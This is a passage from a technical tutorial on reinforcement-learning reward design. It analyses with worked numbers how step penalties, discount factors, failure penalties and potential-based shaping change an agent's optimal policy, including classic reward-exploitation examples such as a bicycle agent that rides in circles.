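| 0 | 0.051 |
| −1 | 0.112 |
| −5 | 0.356 |

The first row is the most worrying case. When an easy partial success gives almost as much reward as the real goal, a penalty of 0.002 is enough to make the agent choose it over the real goal.

The size of the ending bonus is a poor guide to whether quitting is optimal, because the agent collects the bonus at either exit and gains only by collecting it sooner. At γ = 0.999 and c = 0.01, the bonus is ten times the goal reward, yet the optimal policy still goes to the goal. Quitting through the exit with zero reward becomes optimal only when c exceeds 0.055. When the bonus is large, the designer needs to calculate this threshold.

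These limits describe the optimal policy, but an agent that hasn't found the goal yet is choosing between taking the exit and wandering. Wandering forever gives a return of −c/(1 − γ). An exit with a reward of −1 is better than that when the ending bonus exceeds 1, which at γ = 0.99 means any c above 0.0101. So with a penalty of 0.05, the optimal policy is to walk to the goal, but an agent that has only ever found the bad exit may learn to go straight there. If it does, it will reach the goal only through a long series of random actions.

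One remedy is to penalise a failed episode for the steps it avoided. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) describes a system that solves an optimisation problem with as few runs of a slow simulator as possible. The policy loses 1 for each simulator call and nothing otherwise, so it could get a perfect return of 0 by never calling the simulator and never solving the problem. The designers therefore add a final penalty if the episode ends without a solution, equal to the number of unused calls plus 1. With a budget of 50 calls, a failure after 10 calls loses another 41, for a total of −51, which is worse than the −50 for a success that uses all 50 calls.

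In the two-exit example, the corresponding penalty is 99c on the step through the wrong exit, which cancels the bonus for ending the episode there. Leaving through that exit then incurs the same total penalty as wandering forever, and if the exit's reward is 0 or less, no value of c makes taking it optimal.

### Rewards along the way

Even with a single exit, a penalty can change the optimal policy if the task offers other rewards. Suppose the corridor's exit pays 1 as before, but the agent can also make a detour, collect a coin worth 0.2 on step 10 and leave on step 30. At γ = 0.99 and without a penalty, the detour returns 0.930 and the direct walk 0.826, so the optimal policy collects the coin. The detour returns 0.104 more but takes 7.82 more discounted steps, so the optimal policy skips the coin once the penalty exceeds 0.104/7.82 ≈ 0.013 per step. If the coin stands for part of the job,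 such as a second room to clean, a robot trained with that penalty will leave that part undone.

A penalty can also correct a distortion caused by discounting. Yin and colleagues construct a task with two ordinary states and a terminal one. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1, moving back gives γ, and moving from the second state to the terminal one gives −1. At γ = 0.99, each loop between the ordinary states adds −0.01 to the undiscounted return, so the return falls without limit if the agent circles forever, but is −2 if it leaves at the first opportunity. With discounting, the return is −1 for circling and −1.99 for leaving, so the optimal policy is to circle.

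This happens however close γ is to 1, as Yin and colleagues point out, but only because they set the reward for moving back equal to γ. With a fixed reward of 0.9, an agent with γ = 0.99 would leave. A step penalty slightly above 0.0101 also fixes the original version, because it makes the ending bonus larger than the 1 that the agent loses by leaving.

### Taking more risks to save steps

When actions can fail, a penalty far too small to make quitting attractive may still change how much risk the agent takes. The standard example comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four columns, three rows and one blocked cell. An exit in the top right corner gives a reward of +1, and the exit directly below it gives −1. Each move works with probability 0.8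 and otherwise moves the agent to one side. There is no discounting.

| Step penalty c | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| above 0, below 0.0221 | never risks the −1 exit |
| 0.04 | takes the long way round, with a small risk |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | takes the shortest way to +1, past the −1 exit |
| above 1.6284 | heads for the nearest exit, even if it pays −1 |

The chapter counts six more optimal policies for other ranges of the step reward. With the smallest penalties, the agent avoids the risk of slipping into the −1 exit. In the cell next to that exit, it keeps trying to move the opposite way, into the blocked cell, until a failed move carries it up or down. This takes five attempts on average and is no longer optimal once the penalty exceeds 0.0221. If the designer cares only about which exit the agent reaches, even the chapter's usual penalty of 0.04 changes the optimal policy.

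Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, calculates how close some of these decisions are. From the third cell from the left in the bottom row, the agent can reach the +1 exit in three moves past the −1 exit or in seven moves around the blocked cell. At c = 0.04, the expected value of the next cell is 0.651 for the long route and 0.632 for the short one. A slightly larger penalty makes the short route better. Gao also shows the policy for penalties above 1.6284, where the agent heads for the −1 exit even from the first cell, because that exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five.

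Without discounting, a policy's return is its average reward at the exits minus c times its average number of steps. Raising c therefore lowers the return more for policies with longer average episodes, so the optimal policy's average episode length can only fall or stay the same. With discounting, the same is true of the average number of discounted steps. If a designer raises the penalty and episodes get longer by the relevant measure, the cause is a learning problem, because the new optimal policy can't be slower.

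### A positive reward for every step

A positive reward b for every step has the opposite effect. It is equivalent to a penalty of γb/(1 − γ) for ending the episode, so it gives the agent an incentive not to finish.

In the corridor, this makes the optimal policy change abruptly as b increases. At γ = 0.99, the charge is 99b and the exit reward is 1. The optimal policy therefore leaves as soon as possible if b is below 0.0101 and never leaves if b is above it, however far away the exit is. With b = 0.011, for example, walking straight out returns 1.026 and staying for ever returns 1.1. A step penalty of any size would not change the optimal policy here, because the corridor has only one exit.

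At γ = 1, any positive b is too large, because an agent that never exits collects unlimited reward. In Russell and Norvig's grid, the optimal policy then avoids both exits, and its actions are otherwise arbitrary.

A survival reward makes sense if the episode ends only when the agent fails. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a reward of +1 per step until the pole falls matches the goal directly. Designers of simulated walking robots often add a similar "alive bonus" to a reward for speed. This bonus doesn't change the ranking of gaits that never fall, but it increases the future reward lost in a fall. Suppose a safe gait earns 1 per step for speed and a faster one earns 1.5 but sometimes falls, which ends the episode. At γ = 0.99 and without an alive bonus, the faster gait is better if it falls less than once in 198 steps on average. With a bonus of 1 per step, it is better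 only if it falls less than once in 396 steps.

The alive bonus is often also meant to stop the agent from ending episodes early to avoid penalties. Many movement tasks penalize effort or distance from a desired pose, so every step has a negative reward, and many also end the episode when the body leaves a permitted region. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that researchers have given too little attention to the danger of this combination. Ending episodes early usually speeds up learning a great deal, because a simulated pendulum, for example, can no longer collect rewards for hanging straight down. But if each further step brings a penalty, the agent can reduce its total penalty by leaving the region. The paper's remedies are to penalize such an ending, add an alive bonus, or define the reward to be positive from the start.

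An alive bonus also has to be large enough for an untrained agent. If a skilled walker loses 0.3 per step in effort and an untrained one loses 1, a bonus of 0.5 makes it optimal to keep walking. But the untrained agent still has a net loss of 0.5 per step, so it may learn to fall over before it learns to walk.

In the extreme case, the sign of the rewards can determine whether an agent avoids death or seeks it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and show that this is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards are zero or positive, and some other action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that is certain to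 kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it chooses such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 is enough to switch the agent from the first behaviour to the second, even though the differences between the rewards stay the same.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, uses this reversal to find faults in programs that learn a reward from demonstrations. The agent can move between two states until time runs out or step into a terminal state. In one version every reward is +1, so the agent should keep moving, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should leave. Some programs tend to learn rewards that are all positive or all negative, whatever the task. Such a program does well on one version and badly on the other, so a designer who tests it only on a task that suits its bias will overrate it.

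Learned rewards can contain a step penalty or a survival reward that nobody chose. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a method that infers how good each action is from people's preferences between samples of behaviour. Adding the same constant to all the inferred numbers fits those preferences equally well, so the data don't determine the constant. If a designer then uses the numbers as rewards in a task whose episodes vary in length, the arbitrary constant can determine whether the agent tries to finish. The paper solves this by continuing each finished episode with imaginary steps whose reward is exactly 0, which gives the learning program a fixed reference point for the other rewards.

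## Choosing the penalty and the discount factor together

A designer usually knows how the possible outcomes should rank, and has to find a penalty c and a discount factor γ that preserve that ranking. The two must be chosen together because both push the agent to hurry.

### Finding the largest safe penalty

Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 1 by two routes. The safe route takes 20 steps and always works. The risky route takes 10 steps, but in 10% of cases the episode ends on the tenth step with nothing. The designer wants the robot to take the safe route, and can find the largest penalty that allows this in three steps:

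1. List the pairs of outcomes whose order matters, including failures and partial successes.
2. For each outcome, estimate the task return and the number of discounted steps, which is (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) for an episode of T steps.
3. For each pair in which the worse outcome is faster, divide the difference in return by the difference in discounted steps. The smallest result is the limit on c.

A pair in which the better outcome is also the faster one sets no limit, because the penalty only widens its lead.

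Without discounting, the safe route returns 1 and the risky one returns 0.9 on average. The risky route saves 10 steps, so the per-step penalty must stay below 0.1/10 = 0.01 for the safe route to remain the best. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.826 and 0.9 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.822. The difference shrinks to 0.004, but the risky route still saves 8.65 discounted steps, so the limit on the penalty drops to about 0.0005.

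| γ | Safe route, no penalty | Risky route, no penalty | Limit on c | Limit divided by 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.0100 | – |
| 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.892 | 0.0091 | 9.1 |
| 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.860 | 0.0053 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.826 | 0.822 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 0.681 | 0.750 | none | – |

At γ = 0.98, the optimal policy takes the risky route even with no step penalty. Without a penalty, the two routes are equally good when γ¹⁰ = 0.9, or γ ≈ 0.9895. Below that value, no step penalty is small enough to make the safe route optimal, so the designer has to raise γ or change the task reward.

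The limits fall in a nearly straight line because each extra step of discounting removes a fraction 1 − γ of the goal's value. If the goal is worth 1 and episodes are short compared with 1/(1 − γ), this lowers the return about as much as a step penalty of 1 − γ. In this example, the total time pressure from the penalty and discounting can be at most 0.01 per step. A discount factor of 0.995 uses about half of that, and 0.99 uses nearly all of it.

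The last column shows how much the largest safe penalty shifts the agent's starting values. At γ = 0.99, the shift is at most 0.05, which is far too little to guide the search because an untrained network's outputs typically vary between about −1 and 1. At γ = 0.999, the shift can be as large as 9. So a designer who wants a penalty that is both safe and useful may have to raise the discount factor first.

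Sowerby and colleagues point out that raising the discount factor γ makes Q-learning and related methods converge more slowly, since the agent then needs to look further ahead. If the penalty has no useful range at any γ that trains well, higher starting values or a progress reward would be better.

### Getting the estimates right

The limit on the penalty depends on the estimated route lengths, and it is very sensitive to them near the point where the robot would switch routes. Suppose the safe route takes 25 steps instead of 20. Without discounting, the limit falls from 0.01 to 0.0067. At γ = 0.99, the safe route's return falls to 0.786, and the robot takes the risky route even with no penalty. A cautious designer therefore uses a high estimate of the steps needed to reach the better outcome and a low estimate for the worse one.

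If episodes with the same outcome can take different numbers of steps, the designer should calculate the discounted number of steps for each episode and then average the results. Discounting the average length instead gives a slightly different answer, or a very different one if a few episodes are extremely long.

The choice of c can depend more on how failed attempts end than on how successful ones do. In the example, a failure takes 10 steps. If it ended the episode on step 5 instead, the risky route would average 9.5 steps, and the upper limit on c without discounting would fall slightly, to 0.0095. But if a failed robot stayed stuck and kept incurring the penalty until a cut-off at step 200, the risky route would average 29 steps, nine more than the safe one. The step penalty would then favour the safe route, however large c was.

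It can also help to express the penalty as the number of extra steps the agent would take to gain one percentage point of success. Without discounting, and with a goal worth 1 and a failure worth 0, that number is 0.01/c. At c = 0.01, the agent gives up a percentage point of success if doing so saves more than one step. At c = 0.001, it does so only to save more than ten. Many designers would find it hard to say whether 0.001 is a reasonable penalty, but they may well know whether they'd wait ten steps to avoid one failure in a hundred.

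### The thresholds in Russell and Norvig's grid

A choice between two routes has one threshold. When every move can fail, as in Russell and Norvig's grid with exits worth +1 and −1, the agent can trade a little safety for speed in many places, and each trade has its own threshold.

The editions of the textbook differ, so a threshold should be quoted with its edition. The ranges in *Making Complex Decisions* match the third edition, from which *Reinforcement Learning Exercises* (Busa, 2017) takes the same figure. The grid is small enough to solve exactly, and the solution has eight thresholds for positive penalties. These thresholds separate nine policies, and a positive reward per step gives the tenth that the chapter counts.

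The effect on an agent that begins in the starting cell, without discounting, is as follows:

| Step penalty c | Chance of ending at −1 | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0274 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 0.0274 to 0.0850 | 1.4% | 6.7 |
| 0.0850 to 0.4526 | 2.7% | 6.4 |
| 0.4526 to 0.7311 | 3.6% | 6.3 |
| 0.7311 to 1.5643 | 18.9% | 5.9 |
| 1.5643 to 1.6497 | 79.4% | 5.1 |
| above 1.6497 | 89.0% | 5.0 |

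Crossing the other two thresholds, 0.0221 and 0.0448, changes the best move only in cells that an optimal agent starting from the start cell never enters. The chapter gives the first of these, which applies to the corner cell below the −1 exit. In the cell to the left of that exit, pushing against the blocked cell remains optimal until c reaches 0.0274. Two of the chapter's other figures, 0.4278 and 1.6284, are somewhat too low; the exact thresholds are 0.4526 and 1.6497.

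The procedure for two routes reproduces these numbers. For example, the policies on either side of 0.0850 have average exit rewards of 0.9726 and 0.9456 and average lengths of 6.682 and 6.364 steps. Dividing the difference in reward, 0.0270, by the difference in length, 0.318, gives 0.085.

The table also shows that the penalty's effect is uneven. As c rises eightfold, from 0.09 to 0.73, the risk rises by less than one percentage point. Just above 0.73, the risk jumps to 19%, because the agent stops going up from the starting cell and round the top, and instead goes right along the bottom row, past the bad exit. A designer who tested only penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 might wrongly conclude that the size hardly matters.

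Discounting alone can also take the agent past the first of these thresholds. With no step penalty, the agent accepts some risk of the −1 exit once γ falls below about 0.964. Treating discounting as a penalty of about 1 − γ per step would give 0.973 instead. This approximation is rough here partly because discounting also makes a later −1 less bad.

Programs also differ in how they treat the last step. The chapter subtracts 0.04 for every ordinary cell the agent occupies, whereas Hahsler's *MDP* attaches the rewards to moves and doesn't subtract 0.04 for the move into an exit. Every value in Hahsler's version is therefore 0.04 higher, so the starting cell has a value of 0.745 instead of 0.705. Both versions rank policies the same way. If a program applies the penalty and gives the exit reward on the same last step, as in the corridor, the limits on c are 1/γ times as large, or about 1% larger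 at γ = 0.99.

### Letting a program choose the rewards

For a problem as small as this grid, a computer can search for rewards that keep a chosen policy optimal. Sowerby and colleagues do this with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best numbers under linear constraints. The designer specifies the intended action in every state, and the program chooses rewards between −1 and 1 that make each intended action better than any other action in that state by as large a margin as possible.

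Their program also requires the intended policy to remain optimal at a smaller discount factor than the one the agent uses. They call the smallest discount factor at which a reward keeps the intended policy optimal the reward's subjective discount. In the two-route example, the task reward alone has a subjective discount of 0.9895, and adding a penalty of 0.005 raises it to about 0.995. A high value leaves little room to lower the discount factor, and it means the agent must look far ahead for the intended action to come out best.

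On Russell and Norvig's grid, the program set the rewards to −0.0223 per step, +0.6119 at the good exit and −1 at the bad one. The textbook's rewards are −0.04, +1 and −1. Scaled so that the good exit is also worth +1, the program's rewards become −0.036, +1 and −1.63, so its step penalty is slightly smaller than the textbook's and its penalty for the bad exit is much larger. Over 100,000 steps of Q-learning, the agent's preferred action was the intended one 88,364 times on average with the program's rewards and 83,666 times with the textbook's.

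That is a modest gain, and the method needs the probabilities of every move, which designers seldom know. Across the rewards that Sowerby and colleagues generated for the grid, learning went best at an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest. A designer who can solve a simplified model of the task can still use the idea by lowering γ until the best policy changes. If it changes just below the value used in training, the reward is fragile.

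### When a distant goal loses its pull

So far, too much time pressure has made the agent reckless, but a low discount factor can also make it stay where it is. This happens on the six-cell line of Georgiev and colleagues, where each step towards the goal carries a larger penalty than the last.

They mention moving γ closer to 1 as the obvious remedy, but regard it as a heuristic. They are right to doubt it, because the required γ depends on the distance.

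| Steps to the goal | Staying put is optimal below about |
|---|---|
| 5 | γ = 0.916 |
| 10 | γ = 0.98 |
| 20 | γ = 0.995 |
| 50 | γ = 0.9992 |

For long lines, 1 − γ has to be smaller than about 2 divided by the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts this limit to a quarter of its value. A discount factor that works on a small test version of a task may therefore fail on the full-sized one.

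A constant step penalty would even help here. On the six-cell line at γ = 0.9, walking to the goal has a discounted return 1.43 lower than staying put. A penalty of c per step lowers the return from staying put by 10c but the return from walking by only 4.1c, so walking becomes optimal once c exceeds about 0.24.

This help fades with distance, however: at the start, an ending bonus T steps away is worth only γ^T of its full size. If the per-step penalty is the only penalty, even a tiny advantage is enough to make reaching the goal the better choice. But if moving is penalized more than standing still, the advantage may be too small. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of c per step while resting and c + e while moving, with no other reward. Moving to the goal is then better than resting forever only if e/c is less than γ^T/(1 − γ^T).

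| Steps to the goal | Share of the ending bonus that is left at γ = 0.99 | Largest e/c at which moving is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.007 |

Raising c makes the goal more attractive in such a task, but c would have to be very large if the goal is distant. Raising γ works much better. At γ = 0.999, an agent 500 steps from the goal still moves toward it if the extra effort per step is at most 1.5 times the step penalty.

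Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with simulated pedestrians in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*. Each pedestrian loses reward in proportion to the energy it uses. This penalty has a constant part, which applies even when the pedestrian stands still, and a part that grows with the square of its speed. With their typical values, a pedestrian uses the least energy per metre at about 1.3 metres per second, and the penalty per step at that speed is exactly twice the penalty for standing still.

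An episode lasts at most 200 steps of a tenth of a second. Without discounting, walking to the goal at the economical speed incurs a smaller total penalty than standing until time runs out if the goal is less than 100 steps away, or about 13 metres. At γ = 0.99, this distance limit falls to 56 steps, or 7.5 metres, though walking more slowly extends it to about 8 metres. If the goal is farther away than that, the optimal policy under the energy penalty alone is to stand still for the whole episode.

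Experimental results match this calculation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues first trained 40 simulated pedestrians to cross a circle with a reward that guided them to their goals, then switched to the energy penalty. At γ = 0.99, the pedestrians quickly stopped walking, even though they had already learned the way. Adding a single reward for arriving didn't prevent this, at least at the size tested. With γ = 1 throughout, the pedestrians kept walking and used about as little energy as those that also had a guiding reward.

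However, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found training with γ = 1 much less stable in practice, and it worked here with agents that had already learned to reach their goals. An untrained pedestrian's first attempts to walk use energy and usually miss the goal, so it learns to stand still before it has ever experienced the benefit of arriving. No discount factor can solve this problem, which suggests training in two stages, first with some guidance and then with the actual penalties.

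### Penalising failure

If the robot with two routes has to use γ = 0.98, the designer can still make it take the safe route by adding a penalty F to the last step of a failed attempt. Without a step penalty, the safe route becomes optimal once F exceeds 0.83. At γ = 0.99 with a step penalty of 0.01, about twenty times the earlier limit, F has to exceed 0.90. In both cases, a failure penalty about as large as the goal reward is enough.

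*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies how large such a penalty must be in general. The paper assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result and that the agent must never enter certain failure states. The agent must therefore also avoid any state from which every path ends in failure, such as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time.

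They prove that some finite failure penalty always makes the optimal policy both safe and as good as any safe policy can be. Any larger penalty also works, because a safe policy never incurs it, so raising it lowers the return only of policies that fail. This makes the failure penalty easier to choose than the step penalty, which must not exceed an upper limit.

Massiani and colleagues say that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to calculate because it depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the system's dynamics. The discount factor can have a very large effect. If an agent that can no longer avoid failure can delay it for 100 steps, a penalty on failure counts for 37% of its size at γ = 0.99, but only 0.003% at γ = 0.9. The penalty would have to be almost 14,000 times as large at γ = 0.9 to deter the agent equally.

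In theory, a designer could choose an enormous penalty, but Massiani and colleagues advise against it because a very large penalty may discourage the agent from exploring and make the learning problem numerically difficult. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

The guarantee also holds only if some policy never fails. In many real tasks every policy sometimes fails, and a larger failure penalty F then makes the agent accept less risk of failure. By the exchange rate above, one percentage point of success is now worth 0.01(1 + F)/c steps. With c = 0.01 and F = 9, the agent gives up a percentage point only if that saves more than ten steps, compared with more than one step if F = 0.

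### Putting success first

Researchers in automated planning, where the program usually knows the rules of its environment, have long dealt with tasks in which some failure is unavoidable. An infinite failure penalty doesn't work for these tasks, because every policy then has an expected return of minus infinity, so none is better than another. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld analysed two alternatives in 2012, and Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed a version of the second in the same year.

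One alternative is a finite failure penalty, as above. It always gives a ranking, but it can make failing on purpose better than a long route to the goal. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing, with a penalty of 0.01 per step and no discounting. An agent that can fail immediately will do so if the goal is more than 200 steps away. The designer has to check that no starting position is that far from the goal.

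The other option is to rank policies by their chance of success and compare their total penalties only when those chances are equal. The robot then takes the safe route whatever the step penalty, because its chance of success is 100% rather than 90%. If two routes always worked, it would take the shorter one.

A sufficiently small step penalty achieves the same thing in a small problem without discounting. In Russell and Norvig's grid, for any c between 0 and 0.0221, the optimal policy is certain to reach the good exit from every cell and does so in the fewest steps possible. Keeping c below this limit ensures that the penalty only affects the choice between equally successful policies.

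Putting success first is too strict for many tasks, though. A robot that followed this rule would choose a 20,000-step route that succeeds 99.91% of the time over a 20-step route that succeeds 99.90% of the time. Most designers would rather set a minimum success rate and then choose the fastest policy that meets it.

Standard reinforcement learning programs maximise a single number, so they can't apply either rule directly. But a designer can apply the second rule by training agents with different penalties, discarding those that succeed too rarely and keeping the fastest of the rest. On the grid, a minimum success rate of 98% would rule out every penalty above 0.085. Training several agents takes more computing time than training one, but the designer doesn't have to estimate the length of every outcome in advance.

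### Sensitivity when the other rewards are learned

These calculations assume that the designer knows the task reward. If a model produces the other rewards, their size is harder to predict, so a suitable penalty is harder to choose.

In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge which of two situations was closer to the goal, then trained a second model on these judgements to score every situation. The agent's reward at each step was either the score itself or the change in the score since the previous step. The researchers found that both kinds of reward needed a step penalty to stop the agent from exploiting the reward.

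They then varied the penalty on a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a target. When the agent received the score itself, many of the penalties prevented it from learning the task. When it received changes in the score, the learning curves for different penalties stayed much closer together. For this test, they trained the scoring model on correct rankings from a hand-written rule, so mistakes by a language model can't explain the sensitivity to the penalty.

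A more likely explanation is that the score acts like a positive reward for every step. An agent can keep collecting a high score by staying in a promising place, so the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh that score. But the same penalty applies in places with low scores, where it may make every attempt look bad. Rewarding changes in the score avoids this problem, since an agent that stays in one place receives no such reward.

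Lin and colleagues also tried multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks with every step, instead of subtracting a penalty. When the reward was the change in score, a common discount factor of 0.99 worked well. When the reward was the score itself, the discount factor needed tuning too. The evidence is limited because they ran each setting only three times on one small task, but it suggests that a penalty tuned for one learned reward may not suit another, and that the designer should repeat the search whenever the scoring model changes.

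## Adding a progress reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged

An agent that almost never reaches its goal needs a reward for getting closer. But if the designer simply rewards every step toward the goal, the agent can collect more reward by moving around than by reaching it.

### Rewards the agent can collect again and again

The bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) rode in circles because of this problem. It earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away, so it could keep accumulating reward by circling.

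*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a soccer robot with the same fault. The designer wants it to score and adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to a path of four cells with the goal beyond the last one. Every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step to the right between cells. Each of those steps then gives 2, while a step back still gives −1, so every round trip adds 1 to the agent's total. Walking straight to the goal gives a total of 106, but an agent that steps back and forth exceeds that after a little over 200 steps.

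Subtracting 3 from the reward for every step to the left fixes this. A round trip then has a total reward of −2, from the two ordinary step penalties, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it.

### The theorem and its proof

The general form of this remedy starts from a potential Φ, a number for each state that says how promising the state is. At every step, the agent receives the shaping term

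F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

with a potential of 0 once the task is over. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved, in the paper that Klassen's slides present, that adding such a term to any task reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chooses for the potential. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

Klassen's path shows why this works. Give the four cells the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let γ be 0.9. On the direct walk, the shaping terms are:

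| Step | Shaping term | Weight in the return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 1 | 2.700 |
| cell 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.160 |
| cell 3 to 4 | 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 | 0.81 | 1.701 |
| cell 4 to goal | 0 − 9 = −9 | 0.729 | −6.561 |

The contributions add up to 0. Arriving in cell 2 adds 0.9 × 3 to the return, and leaving it subtracts 3 weighted by 0.9, so the two cancel. The same happens in every cell the agent passes through. If the agent first goes back from cell 2 to cell 1 and then walks to the goal, the six shaping terms also add up to 0.

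In general, for an episode of T steps that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T, everything cancels except the two ends:

sum of the discounted shaping terms = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task has ended, Φ(s_T) is 0. If the episode never ends, γ^T Φ(s_T) approaches 0 as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot change. In the example, an agent that starts in cell 2 loses 3.

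Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return from a given state by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, so a policy whose return is 0.02 below the best is still 0.02 below it after shaping.

The shaping term must use the same γ as the agent. Parr notes that designers sometimes leave it out and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. Suppose they do this in the 20-cell corridor with γ = 0.99 and a potential that rises evenly from 0 in cell 1 to 2 in cell 20. Leaving from cell 20 gives 1 − 2 = −1, while stepping between cells 19 and 20 forever gives a total of about −0.05, so the optimal policy never leaves. With the exact formula, staying gives a total of −2, so leaving is better.

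### What the necessity result claims

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing inputs for machine-learning models, restates in full. If a shaping term isn't potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one. The term may still leave the best policy unchanged in the designer's own task.

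A plain step penalty isn't potential-based, but it leaves the best policy unchanged when γ is below 1 and the task has a single exit. With a second exit, a large penalty can make quitting optimal.

The original proof also allows any action to lead from any state to any other. Real tasks rule out most such moves; for example, an agent in cell 3 can't jump to cell 17. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that, for certain patterns of possible moves, potential-based terms are still the only additive terms guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged when the designer knows only the pattern.

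Someone who knows the task reward and the transition probabilities can change the reward in more ways without changing the optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve them. Using these additional changes requires the kind of calculation that the previous two sections made for step penalties, and a potential is attractive because it avoids that calculation.

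### A potential works like a set of starting Q-values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping term, while the other instead starts with each Q-value higher by the potential of the state. If both go through the same experiences, every update changes their Q-tables by the same amount.

For example, suppose both agents step from cell 2 to cell 3 on Klassen's path, with γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.5 and a task reward of 0. The first agent's Q-value starts at 0, and the shaping term of 2.4 raises it to 1.2. The second agent's Q-value starts at 3 and its target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so its value rises to 4.2, also an increase of 1.2.

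The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing the Q-values of the available actions will behave identically with either table. This includes agents that always take the best action, agents that occasionally take a random one, and agents that use softmax, which gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability.

Because of this equivalence, a designer who keeps the Q-values in a table can use the potential as their starting values and leave the reward alone. But Wiewiora warns that a potential that makes the starting values too low can bring back the exponentially long searches that Koenig and Simmons analysed.

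If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the two tables no longer differ by the same amount for every action. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the agent must then add the potential back to its Q-values when it chooses an action to keep the guarantee.

The ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state. With it, the best action in every state has a shaped value of 0 and all others are negative, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. Designers don't know those returns, but they can estimate them. In one of the grids that Klassen describes, every step gives a reward of −1, and a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent d cells from the goal therefore needs roughly d/0.8 steps, so the potential is −d/0.8.

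In a second grid, the agent must collect four flags in order before it goes to the goal. The potential is based on the number of stages left. If the whole task takes about t steps and the agent has collected n flags, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. With t = 40 and two flags collected, it is −20. The 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is halfway through its current stage.

Even the ideal potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tried it on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. The agent soon found good routes when its Q-values started at 0, but it hadn't converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Starting at 1 made it test every action, and starting at −1 made it repeat its early choices.

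### A step penalty that can't change the optimal policy

If every state has the same potential k, an ordinary step has the shaping term γk − k = −(1 − γ)k. That is a step penalty. For it to equal −c, the potential has to be

k = c/(1 − γ)

On the final step, the potential drops to 0 and the shaping term is −c/(1 − γ). A step penalty that leaves the optimal policy unchanged therefore subtracts c on every earlier step and c/(1 − γ) on the last. This identity comes from Müller and Kudenko. Sun and colleagues' constant shift lacks the larger final penalty.

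The final charge removes the hidden bonus for ending early. The bonus is γc/(1 − γ), and adding it to the ordinary penalty c gives c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the charge is 1, and the corridor's returns are:

| Steps to the exit | No penalty | Ordinary step penalty | Invariant step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.826 | 0.644 | −0.174 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.345 | −0.324 |
| Difference | 0.150 | 0.299 | 0.150 |

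The ordinary penalty doubles the advantage of the shorter walk, while the invariant penalty subtracts exactly 1 from the return of both walks and so leaves that advantage unchanged. In the earlier example, quitting through an exit with no reward became optimal under the ordinary penalty once c exceeded 0.051. The invariant penalty lowers the return through either exit by 100c, so quitting is not optimal at any value of c.

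The penalty still has the same effect as raising the starting Q-values by c/(1 − γ), so it gives a neural network an optimistic start without changing the optimal policy.

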